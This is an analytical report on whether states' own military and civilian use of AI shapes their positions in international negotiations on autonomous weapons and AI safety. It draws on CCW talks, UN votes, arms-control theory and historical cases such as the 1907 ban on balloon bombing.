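# Does a state's own use of AI shape the safety positions it takes internationally?

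## What counts as a state's use of AI, and where does it take positions?

Governments are negotiating international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while they put it to work in their own armed forces and ministries. The longest-running of these talks deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries backed binding rules on such weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). States' positions only partly fit the idea that they protect what they use. The three opponents are all big arms producers, but China invests heavily in autonomous weapons and says it wants a treaty, though only when "conditions are mature", and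 France and Germany, which also have large arms industries, are pressing for regulation. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports both positions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts states with a declared military interest in these weapons among the supporters of negotiations.

Whether a state's own use of AI shifts its position, and in which direction, depends first on how one defines "use" and "position".

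### Degrees of use

Adoption here means a state's own use of AI, and it comes in degrees. The lowest is development. China's Jiutian, a large drone that carries a swarm of smaller ones, made its first successful flight in December 2025. Next comes fielding, when the armed forces have a system in service, whether or not they have used it in combat. US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can automatically find, track and shoot at incoming missiles, since 1980. The next degree is combat use. Israel used Lavender, software that picks out suspected militants as targets, in Gaza. The last kind is routine use in civilian government. US federal agencies had adopted the AI company Anthropic's products widely enough that in 2026 President Trump ordered every agency to stop using them. He did so after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous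 weapons.

Civilian use of AI is not really a higher level than combat use on a single scale, because a country's tax office can rely on AI while its army uses none.

The examples also show that military AI and autonomous weapons overlap but are not the same thing. Phalanx follows fixed rules and doesn't need modern machine learning. Creutz points out that predefined sequences of actions can also produce autonomy, as in Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack. Lavender, by contrast, uses AI but doesn't fire weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore cover Phalanx, a forty-year-old naval gun, but not the targeting software that has drawn so much of the recent alarm. A government with a great deal of military AI may have little or a lot to lose from such a treaty, depending on how much of that AI is in autonomous weapons.

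Combat use is the hardest degree of adoption to establish. Creutz finds it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone on a battlefield. The most commonly cited case is from Libya in 2020, where a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone allegedly hunted down fighters, but neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to confirm or deny that such cases qualify. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* reports that both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. It also quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, as saying, "We strive for full autonomy." That statement and the "AI Acceleration Strategy" that the US administration adopted in January 2026 both describe aims, which this report does not count as adoption. Secrecy about combat use and publicity about aims make adoption difficult to measure across many states.

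### What counts as a position

A state's position consists of its statements, drafting proposals, votes, endorsements and vetoes in a negotiation. Some of these actions carry more weight than others because a government risks or gives up more by taking them.

A speech commits a state to very little. In September 2024 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that militaries were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and promised that "the UK will lead again". The speech did not settle whether his ministers supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. They faced that question a month later, and Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, compared it with Starmer's words.

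Support shrinks as the request gets more specific. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, records 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in general and 76 in favour of starting negotiations from the text then under discussion. Some of the 76 had never called for a binding instrument, so they are not simply a subset of the 130. How often a state speaks does not show which position it holds. Of the 26 states that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had declared no position.

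Drafting a proposal reveals more about a government's position than voting or endorsing does, because the government has to state what it wants. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). That committed them to a legal form and a date. A vote also records a country's position, though usually on a text that somebody else wrote, and an endorsement covers a whole declaration, including any parts the government dislikes.

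A veto does a state more diplomatic harm than any other act, because the state blocks something that most other participants want and takes the blame for it. A veto is therefore the best evidence of what a government will not accept.

A state softens its position on a named issue when it asks for weaker international rules than it did before, and sharpens it when it asks for stronger ones. A government that has always refused a ban is therefore not softening when it refuses again.

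The comparison also has to use the same question both times. Israel abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, and it voted no in October 2026. The 2024 resolution only noted calls for urgent steps towards regulation, while the 2026 one called for advancing to negotiations. Israel's support for regulation may have weakened between the votes, but a government whose views had not changed could also have cast both.

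### The law the talks start from

International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The parties to the Geneva talks agree that it already covers autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), by two legal scholars at the University of British Columbia, sorts states into three camps: traditionalists such as the United States, Russia and Israel, who think existing law is enough; prohibitionists such as Serbia and Kiribati, who want a new treaty with a categorical ban; and dualists, who want a treaty that bans some uses and regulates others.

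Within existing law, traditionalists rely on weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result. Russia, which is a party, stresses that the article does not prescribe a method. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

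The dualists propose what is called the two-tier approach. The upper tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and the lower tier would regulate the rest, for instance through limits on targets, duration and area, or through requirements for human involvement. This approach has replaced the full pre-emptive ban as the centre of the debate. Weapons that cannot comply with the law are already unlawful, so a traditionalist can accept the upper tier as a restatement of existing law while still objecting to a treaty. China accepts the approach in principle. Support for the approach is therefore weak evidence of a state's position unless the state also specifies what it would put in each tier and whether it wants the result in a treaty.

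Definitions matter for the same reason. The working text in Geneva describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user, but it leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Such an exclusion is an exemption, meaning a clause or definition that keeps a state's existing weapons outside the rule. A government can back a strict ban without giving up any military capability if the definition is narrow enough to exclude its own weapons.

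### Five issues on which a state can move

A state can soften its position on one issue and harden it on another in the same week, so the record has to cover at least five issues separately.

| Issue | A stronger request | A weaker request |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Kiribati: ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence or contact would trigger | Russia: no new limits |
| Human control | Netherlands: outlaw systems that can change their own task or rules of engagement without human approval | Russia: humans should have control, but each state decides how |
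| Testing | Name reliability, predictability and traceability in the international text | Leave each state to review its weapons in its own way |
| Acknowledgement of risk | Name particular dangers in a joint declaration | Speak of the benefits only |
| Legal form | A new binding protocol | Voluntary guidelines |

Russia's entries show why a single scale from "for" to "against" would mislead. Russia rejects any prohibition on these weapons but agrees that humans should have control over them, including a way to deactivate them. It refuses to let others define that control and rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States also rejects that phrase as a standard, arguing that no "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context.

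Negotiators can remove testing from a text while keeping other parts. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the report adopted by the expert group in Geneva in September 2026 no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. It blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support, but still judged what remained a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Italy, by contrast, had treated testing and operator training as one way to distinguish permissible autonomous weapons from impermissible ones.

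Governments can support the same legal form for opposite purposes, and only the rest of a government's record shows which purpose it has. New Zealand supports non-binding guidelines as a step towards a treaty. The United States and Russia have made clear that they prefer guidelines to a treaty, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

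### Four kinds of forum

States take these positions in several largely separate forums. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, thought governments might be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Each forum also makes decisions differently, which affects how much an outsider can learn from a state's actions there.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which its 128 parties attach protocols on particular weapons. It has five protocols, the newest from 2003, and one of them banned blinding lasers before they came into use. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, its recent task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what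 kind of instrument it would be. That last condition let governments take part for years without declaring whether they wanted a treaty.

Consensus lets any single country block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so others that would have blocked it can keep quiet. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), both countries sought cuts to the text during the week of talks in November 2026, but in the last hours it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate". The United States got an outcome close to what it had wanted, and it never became clear whether it would have blocked the word alone. A less conspicuous government that dislikes a treaty can likewise join the majority calling for one, confident that Russia will object. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty,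 and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so accounts of who refused what rest largely on what delegates told reporters.

The final text of such a conference is also poor evidence of the supporters' positions, because they gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. A state that accepts a weak compromise has not necessarily softened its position, and its opening proposal is a better guide to what it wanted.

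The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Diplomats who took the subject there for consultations in 2025 hoped to put pressure on the military powers that resist regulation, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Voting yes committed a state to little, because the resolution sent the matter back to a forum where Russia could stop it. The five no votes, from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, are better evidence of a state's position, because a foreign ministry would not join that group by accident. Abstentions are less clear and have to be explained by evidence from outside the vote. Creutz suggests that the Baltic states, Poland and Romania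 have abstained in such votes to keep their options open against Russia. The threat from Russia would give them that motive whether or not they used much AI themselves.

States endorse the declarations of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) voluntarily. The Netherlands started the summits to widen discussion from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. They have met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026), and the next is due in Nairobi in April 2027. No government can block another's signature, so each decides for itself whether to sign, and many decline. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to the trade publication Capacity. Signing creates no legal obligation. A missing signature is not always a refusal, because some states never attended. Just Security notes that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion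 of Ukraine, so Russia's absence from a list of signatories is no evidence of its view of the text.

The AI safety summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, also end in declarations without legal force. They cover AI in general, especially the most capable general-purpose models, so a state's use of AI in civilian government is the kind of use most likely to affect its position there. A government that signs accepts that certain risks exist but takes on no duty to limit its own systems. A refusal to sign is harder to interpret, because the declarations cover much more than safety and the government may object to a passage on another subject.

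## Why would using AI change what a state asks of others?

If a government has put an autonomous weapon into service, a treaty could take that weapon away or protect the government's lead over others. The government has also seen the weapon go wrong in ways that other governments have not. Using AI can therefore give a state reasons to seek either weaker or stricter rules, so almost any change in its position could be attributed to adoption. The arguments are worth testing only where each predicts something specific, such as which issue a state will change its position on and when.

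### Why a user might ask for less

The simplest argument is that armed forces come to depend on the AI systems they use. Once they have bought a system, trained crews on it and planned operations around it, a prohibition would take away a capability they count on rather than just an option, so their government asks for a weaker rule or for none. Sceptics of arms control regard this as almost inevitable for hostile states. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, dismisses the hope that such states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

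If a state softens its position because a rule would burden it, it would do so only on rules that cover its own systems, and only once it depends on those systems or expects to. A navy whose only autonomous weapons are anti-missile guns, for example, would resist a ban on those guns but not a ban on drones that hunt people. A state that softens on every rule, including rules on weapons it has never owned, probably has some other reason. The clearest evidence against the argument would be a government that deploys a system and keeps calling for a rule that would ban it.

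Using AI may also change who writes a state's position. Diplomats and lawyers can draft alone while a weapon is still hypothetical. Once it is in service, the defence ministry and the supplier know best how a clause would affect it, so the foreign ministry has to consult them, and they object to wording that would hamper the system or the contract. Their interests are not always the state's. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the Soviet military resisted on-site inspection of its missiles in the 1980s, until the political leadership concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Private firms can have similar influence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Both treaties went ahead, so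 these groups affected the terms of inspection more than whether there was a rule at all. If it matters who drafts a state's position, the position should change when a different ministry takes over the drafting, even if the number of weapons stays the same.

Another argument is that using AI changes what people consider acceptable. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, separate fundamental norms, which concern what is morally or legally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation such as an army. They think new norms come from developing, testing and using weapons, mostly out of public view, and not only from the open debate where scholars usually look for them. In their account, operators settle on a division of labour between crew and machine, other forces copy it so as not to fall behind,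 and it comes to look like the right way of doing things. Bode and Huelss (2017) give the precedent of unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had already agreed.

Air defence is the best-documented case. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features and cited an estimate that 89 states operate weapons of this type. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system detects and fires within preset limits, and the operator can abort. When a missile is seconds away, an operator who has to approve an attack has hardly more time to think than one who can only veto it. Bode and Watts argue that real control requires an operator to understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's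 choice. They found that operators often could not do this. After systems shot down airliners and friendly military aircraft, armed forces adjusted their tactics but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

The UN talks have mostly left these weapons alone. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". The campaign has no weapons of its own to protect, so its statement is better evidence of a shared standard than a similar one from a defence ministry would be. But it doesn't prove that states' use of these weapons created the standard. The campaign gave reasons that might have persuaded it anyway: the systems operate within tight limits, shoot at munitions and let a human override them.

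Governments and commentators do draw on what militaries already do when arguing about what the rules should be. Asked about human control in 2014, Lord Astor, then a junior British defence minister, said that a human authorised every release of weapons and that humans also acquired all the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. His description of British practice, including the exception, served as an account of what control required. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further and cites ship self-defence systems as cases where keeping a human in the loop works less well than leaving one out.

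This argument is hard to test partly because the standard spreads. If practice in some thirty navies changes what all states accept, the positions of users and non-users will shift together, and comparing them will show little even if Bode and Huelss are right. It makes more sense to follow one government's wording over time. Suppose a government once called for a human to approve every attack, then fielded a system that needs only supervision, and now asks only for supervision. That would support their argument. A government that kept the stricter wording and changed how it operated the weapon to comply would be evidence against it.

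### Why a user might ask for more

A state that already has a technology may want rules that bind latecomers more than itself. Because it already has weapons, test data and trained crews, a rule against acquiring or selling such systems would hinder it little and a newcomer a great deal. The usual precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe summarise research in which the superpowers, despite their rivalry, colluded to set up the treaty and coerced other states into joining. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as an ordinary purpose of arms control negotiations. Coe and Vaynman cite Maurer's finding that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

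A government that wants to bind latecomers would probably propose export controls or thresholds that its own systems already meet, and say little about existing stocks. This motive would not explain support for a rule that restricted that government most. The motive should also weaken as more states adopt military AI, because fewer latecomers remain to bind. Commercial competition quickly made drones cheap, and if the price of military AI fell similarly, early adopters would have little advantage left for such a rule to protect.

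Experience of failure could push the same way. A government whose units find that a system misidentifies targets may conclude that other countries' systems probably do too, and that those errors could hit its own forces or start a war. The evidence so far offers little support for this. The air defence failures led to changes in tactics, and Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that even the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack did much to make governments more open to arms control. If experience does matter, a state should make stricter requests of others soon after a failure it knows about, more likely on testing or human control than on prohibition. If it fixes its own systems but asks nothing new of other states, that would count against the argument.

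Allies and the public may also demand assurance. An ally whose aircraft fly near another country's automated missile batteries has good reason to want common standards, since the American Patriot system has shot down friendly aircraft. Public opinion is less predictable. Bode and Huelss cite early polling in which support for autonomous weapons could depend on whether they protected the country's own troops or were a response to another country's programme. A frightened public may therefore want its government to ask less of other states. If this argument is right, governments should change their positions mainly where they answer to a parliament or allies, and mainly on issues where they can easily offer reassurance, for example by acknowledging risks in a joint declaration.

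### Supporting the rule and keeping the weapon

A government can avoid much of this conflict by supporting a rule that exempts its own systems, for instance through a narrow definition. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Bode and Huelss say this arguably defined away the problems of weapons likely to exist soon, because a ban on autonomous weapons in that sense would require Britain to give up almost nothing. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, later urged Parliament to have the definition aligned with those of allies such as the United States.

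The expert group in Geneva has had to deal with the same problem. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a provisional draft from December of that year, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention. It added that a system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target. Without that sentence, a state could have argued that whoever programs an air defence battery controls everything it later fires at. Because the draft requires a weapon to both identify and select its target, a state can still escape the rule by having a person do either one. The wording "identify or select" would cover that weapon.

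A state can have principled reasons for wanting an exemption. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single standard of human control for every weapon may be too restrictive, since milder control might be enough for some systems that defend against incoming rockets and missiles. One test of a state's motive is whether the exemption depends on a property of the weapon, such as firing only at munitions, or on which weapons the state owns. If a government asks for a wider exemption after buying a new kind of weapon, self-interest is the more likely explanation.

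Many governments probably assume that a treaty on autonomous weapons would exempt some they already use. At least 89 states operate air defence systems with some autonomy, and 130 favour a binding treaty. There are fewer than 200 states, so at least 20 must be in both groups. Either they are willing to give these systems up, which seems unlikely, or they expect the treaty to let them keep them. As armies adopt more kinds of autonomous weapon, they will want more exemptions, and a treaty that grants them all could cover very little.

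### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a state's losses under a rule interact with exemptions from it. Suppose a proposed rule would cut a rival's capability from 10 to 5, which the state values as a gain of 5. The rule would also remove all of the state's own capability of the same kind.

| Case (illustration only) | State's loss | Rival's loss | Net gain | Position |
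|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user with 2 units | 2 | 5 | 3 | Supports |
| Heavy user with 10 units | 10 | 5 | −5 | Opposes |
| Heavy user, 80% of its systems exempt | 2 | 5 | 3 | Supports |
| Heavy user, rival gets the same exemption | 2 | 1 | −1 | Opposes |

The state changes sides at 5 units, even if nothing else about it changes, including its government and its view of the rival. An exemption for 80% of its systems restores the original gain of 3, but only if the rival gets no exemption. If both sides get one, the rival gives up 1 unit instead of 5, and the state opposes the rule again. Negotiators therefore have reason to argue over which systems a definition covers even when they agree on the rule.

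The rival's strength matters just as much. If the rival had 30 units, half of them would be worth 15, and the heavy user would gain 5 on balance and support the rule without an exemption. Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, argues that a threatened state has more need of weapons but also more to gain from limits on its enemy. He expects the two effects roughly to cancel out, except when a lesser power faces a major one, because major powers can shape agreements to leave themselves largely unrestricted. Buying more weapons is therefore not the same as opposing limits, although researchers have often used the first as a measure of the second.

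The arithmetic includes only one rival and leaves out allies, cheating, civilian lives and reputation. It also assumes that the rule will take effect, which is far from certain in a forum where Russia can block it. Domestic politics is missing too, although uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can itself make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

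### Inspections that show too much

Cheating matters because a limit is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying. Inspections could reveal cheating, but Coe and Vaynman explain that states often refuse them because inspectors who can see whether a base holds banned weapons can also see how to attack it.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches for it. A deal holds only if the first state has more to lose by cheating than to gain. Where the second state relies on its own intelligence, the condition is

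δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, at which point everyone finds out, and τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides by preventing an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the cheater can lose, weighted by the chance of discovery, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

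A faster or more decisive weapon makes cheating more tempting, which raises the minimum openness needed to catch it. If intelligence gathering alone cannot provide that much openness, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors. But past a certain degree of openness, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the openness needed to catch cheating is below that limit. Coe and Vaynman find that where inspection reveals nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

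In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. American negotiators later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles, and the two sides reached agreement in 1987.

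Wider use of AI would probably narrow the range of deals that both sides could accept. If forces can add an autonomous mode quickly, perhaps through a software update, other states need to inspect more closely. If the same software also runs targeting and communications, a closer inspection reveals more. Heavy users would then be likely to prefer rules that involve no inspection, such as political declarations or national weapons reviews. Offering a state the same limit without inspection would test whether secrecy is its true objection, because a state that still refuses has some other reason.

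Weak states can also want secrecy. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because its stocks were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little. A state with hardly any military AI might resist inspections for the same reason, and an observer who saw only the refusal could mistake that state for a heavy user.

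### When a technology is everywhere

Vaynman and Volpe extend this reasoning from states to technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Detecting a violation takes more intrusive inspection when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, inspectors learn about far more than the weapon in question.

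| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits possible with little or restricted inspection: warships |
| Military use hard to tell apart | Limits possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones since 2006, cyber weapons |

They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of them in more than one period. Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

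A technology can move into the dead zone as its use spreads, which matters most for AI. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear and similar weapons out of orbit, with no provision for inspection. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The superpowers limited missiles in the same period, so bad relations alone do not explain the failures.

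Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone and international controls on its military uses to face "insurmountable challenges". That forecast goes further than their evidence, because they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They also explain which agreements are feasible rather than which ones states ask for, and governments regularly ask for things they know they are unlikely to get.

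Still, their argument, unlike the others, implies that prospects for a verified limit should worsen for light and heavy users alike, because they depend on how far the technology has spread worldwide. They suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of possession, since outsiders can observe what a weapon does without seeing its code, though only after the damage is done. A government that gave up on a ban and began asking for strict rules on where and how forces may use autonomous weapons would fit this reasoning. It would be asking for less prohibition and perhaps more human control, for reasons that had little to do with its own arsenal.

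### Opposition that comes first

All of this assumes that a state's use of AI shapes its position, but the position may come first. A government that has decided to reject limits has no reason to wait for a treaty before it builds AI systems, so it adopts them faster. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, the state that could arm does so and keeps inspectors out if there is no deal. A state that helps prevent an agreement therefore gives both itself and its rivals a reason to adopt AI.

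Comparing states at a single point in time can't show whether their AI programmes shaped their positions or the reverse. Bode and Huelss noted that none of the major developers was among the 22 countries calling for a pre-emptive ban in November 2017. Those developers may have opposed a ban to protect their programmes, or they may have had programmes because they never intended to accept a ban. A serious threat from a neighbour could also have led them both to develop the programmes and to oppose a ban.

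Dates give some evidence of whether a state's use of AI shaped its position. If a state opposed limits years before it had any AI weapons to protect, its use cannot have created the opposition, though it may have hardened it. But a government that expects to field a weapon in five years may start opposing limits on it now. Programmes that fail for technical reasons offer a better test, because the government did not choose the outcome. If it still opposes limits after the weapon has failed and it has no replacement planned, the weapon was probably not the reason.

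## Did states that already had earlier weapons oppose limits on them?

States that already had a weapon sometimes opposed limits on it, but owning it was seldom the only reason. France was the leading air power in 1907 and opposed renewing a ban on bombing from the air. Britain had one of the world's largest submarine fleets in 1921 and offered to scrap all of it if the other naval powers did the same. In 2025 five European countries gave notice that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, although they no longer had stockpiles.

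A state might oppose limits on a weapon because it already has the weapon, because the weapon is militarily useful, or because the state faces a threat. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the three conditions usually occur together. For example, a state with a dangerous neighbour buys the weapons it expects to need. The most useful cases are those where one condition changed while the other two stayed roughly the same.

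### What the statistical studies measured

The study closest to this question, *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, concerns the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It covers about 20 countries with a recent history of civil conflict, up to 2009. In all of them, the organisation Geneva Call was asking rebel groups, which cannot join the convention, to sign a similar pledge. Each observation pairs a government with one rebel group in one year.

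In a given year, the odds of signing were about a third as high for governments that had used mines as for other governments. This estimate, based on 217 observations, barely meets the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance (coefficient −1.113, standard error 0.677). The statistical evidence was much stronger in a second model, which used 310 observations and estimated the government's signature, the rebels' signature and the use of mines together.

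Neither model shows that using mines made a government reluctant to sign. The measure covers mine use after 1997, when the convention was already open for signature. A government that had decided not to join remained free to lay mines, so that decision could explain its mine use. The measure also includes improvised bombs, and only eight of the signings counted were by governments.

Gleditsch and colleagues explain a government's choice as a trade-off between the military value it would lose by giving up mines (w) and the reputation it would gain by signing first (r). A government that intends to comply signs first if r is greater than w. If it waits and the rebels it is fighting sign, refusing would then lose it 2r in reputation, so it signs if 2r is greater than w. With invented figures of 15 for w and 10 for r, it would refuse at first but sign after the rebels did. In this model, a government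 can own many mines and still sign if they have little military value to it. The data cannot really test the second step, because only eight observations cover governments whose opponents had already signed.

The study also found that governments that weren't using mines were the most likely to join the treaty. After allowing for this, membership had no clear effect on whether a government used them. Many parties had probably already decided not to use mines before they signed.

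Almost every state owns small arms, so possession cannot explain why governments disagree about controlling the trade in them. For *Toward Internationally Regulated Goods*, Efrat (2010) interviewed officials from 118 countries in June and July 2006, mostly in New York around a UN conference on the subject. He scored each government from 0 to 5 according to whether it wanted rules to cover the legal trade, to be legally binding and to have a stronger compliance mechanism. Having state-owned arms exporters cut the probability of the top score by 29 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 45), while privately owned exporters made no significant difference. The government's own stake in the sales apparently mattered more than the presence of an arms industry. The finding is less secure than it first appears, because it weakened to the 10% significance level in a smaller sample of 94 countries that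 used homicide rates to measure the harm from guns.

Other characteristics mattered at least as much. Going from a complete autocracy to a full democracy raised the probability of the top score from 11% to 63%. Efrat attributes this to undemocratic governments depending on guns to stay in power, which is a form of military value. Suffering from gun violence increased support for limits. A homicide rate like Brazil's instead of France's raised the probability of the top score by 36 percentage points. A government's domestic gun laws did not reliably predict its international position. China and Egypt had strict gun control and scored 0 and 1, while Finland and Switzerland had fairly liberal gun laws and scored 5. The interviews took place only once, however, so they cannot show whether any government changed its position after it acquired an export industry.

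Risse used by far the largest sample, but he aimed to measure threat rather than possession. He hand-coded 1,178 arms control resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted after the Cold War, and scored each state's votes. A coefficient of −0.005 means a state votes one step more negatively, for instance abstaining instead of voting yes, on one resolution in every 100. The table converts his main results at that rate. These results come from several models, so small differences between rows mean little.

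| Characteristic of the state | Coefficient | Approximate effect per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Has a rival state | −0.001, not significant | None |
| Lesser power with a major-power rival | −0.010 | 2 votes more negative |
| In a civil war (conventional weapons only) | +0.008 | 1 or 2 votes more positive |
| Member of NATO | −0.012 | 2 votes more negative |
| Has nuclear weapons | −0.057 | 11 votes more negative |

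Earlier studies mostly found that threatened states arm more, but Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, finds that on the whole they do not vote against limits more often. Rivalry in general had no meaningful effect, except among lesser powers with a major-power rival. Risse had expected both results. He acknowledges, however, that threats may not matter at all, rather than pushing states both towards and away from supporting limits.

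Nuclear weapons have the largest coefficient in the table, but it can't easily be read as the effect of possessing them. Risse included them only as a control. Many of the resolutions call for nuclear disarmament, which would place heavy demands on only a handful of states. Most of the nuclear powers also had the weapons throughout the period, so the coefficient compares their votes with those of other countries rather than with their own votes before they had them. By contrast, hosting one of the world's hundred largest arms companies made no significant difference to a state's votes.

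The civil war result suggests that heavy users of a weapon may still want rules for it. Risse (2025), in *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, argues that governments design arms control measures to restrict mainly rebels. In his dissertation, he also examined 446 speeches by governments fighting civil wars. Of the 122 that mentioned the war to justify a position, 116 cited benefits of arms control and 29 cited drawbacks. Russia rejected a mine ban in 1996 because it had no affordable substitute for use against armed groups on its territory, not because it wanted to protect its stockpile. A government that uses AI in war could similarly support a strict rule against supplying autonomous weapons to armed groups while opposing any limit on its own weapons.

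### Air power in 1907

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons then drifted with the wind. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), the American delegate William Crozier thought such attacks were too inaccurate to give anyone a military advantage, but he proposed the time limit because he expected the technology to improve. France ratified the ban in 1900, according to the entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

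By the second conference, in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships. France led in military aviation, Germany had a substantial fleet, and Russia's was growing quickly. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. *Peace Conference*, a press cable from that August on Papers Past, reports 30 powers in favour, 5 against (including France and Russia) and 9 abstentions. Germany was among the 30, but only on condition that everyone agreed, which it could be fairly sure would not happen.

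Britain and the United States had hardly any military aircraft, and they were the only great powers to ratify the 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons. Schindler and Toman say, in a note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, that advances in aerial navigation had made many states, especially the great powers, more hesitant about a ban. Britain, which had stayed out of the 1899 ban, moved towards a prohibition while France moved away from one.

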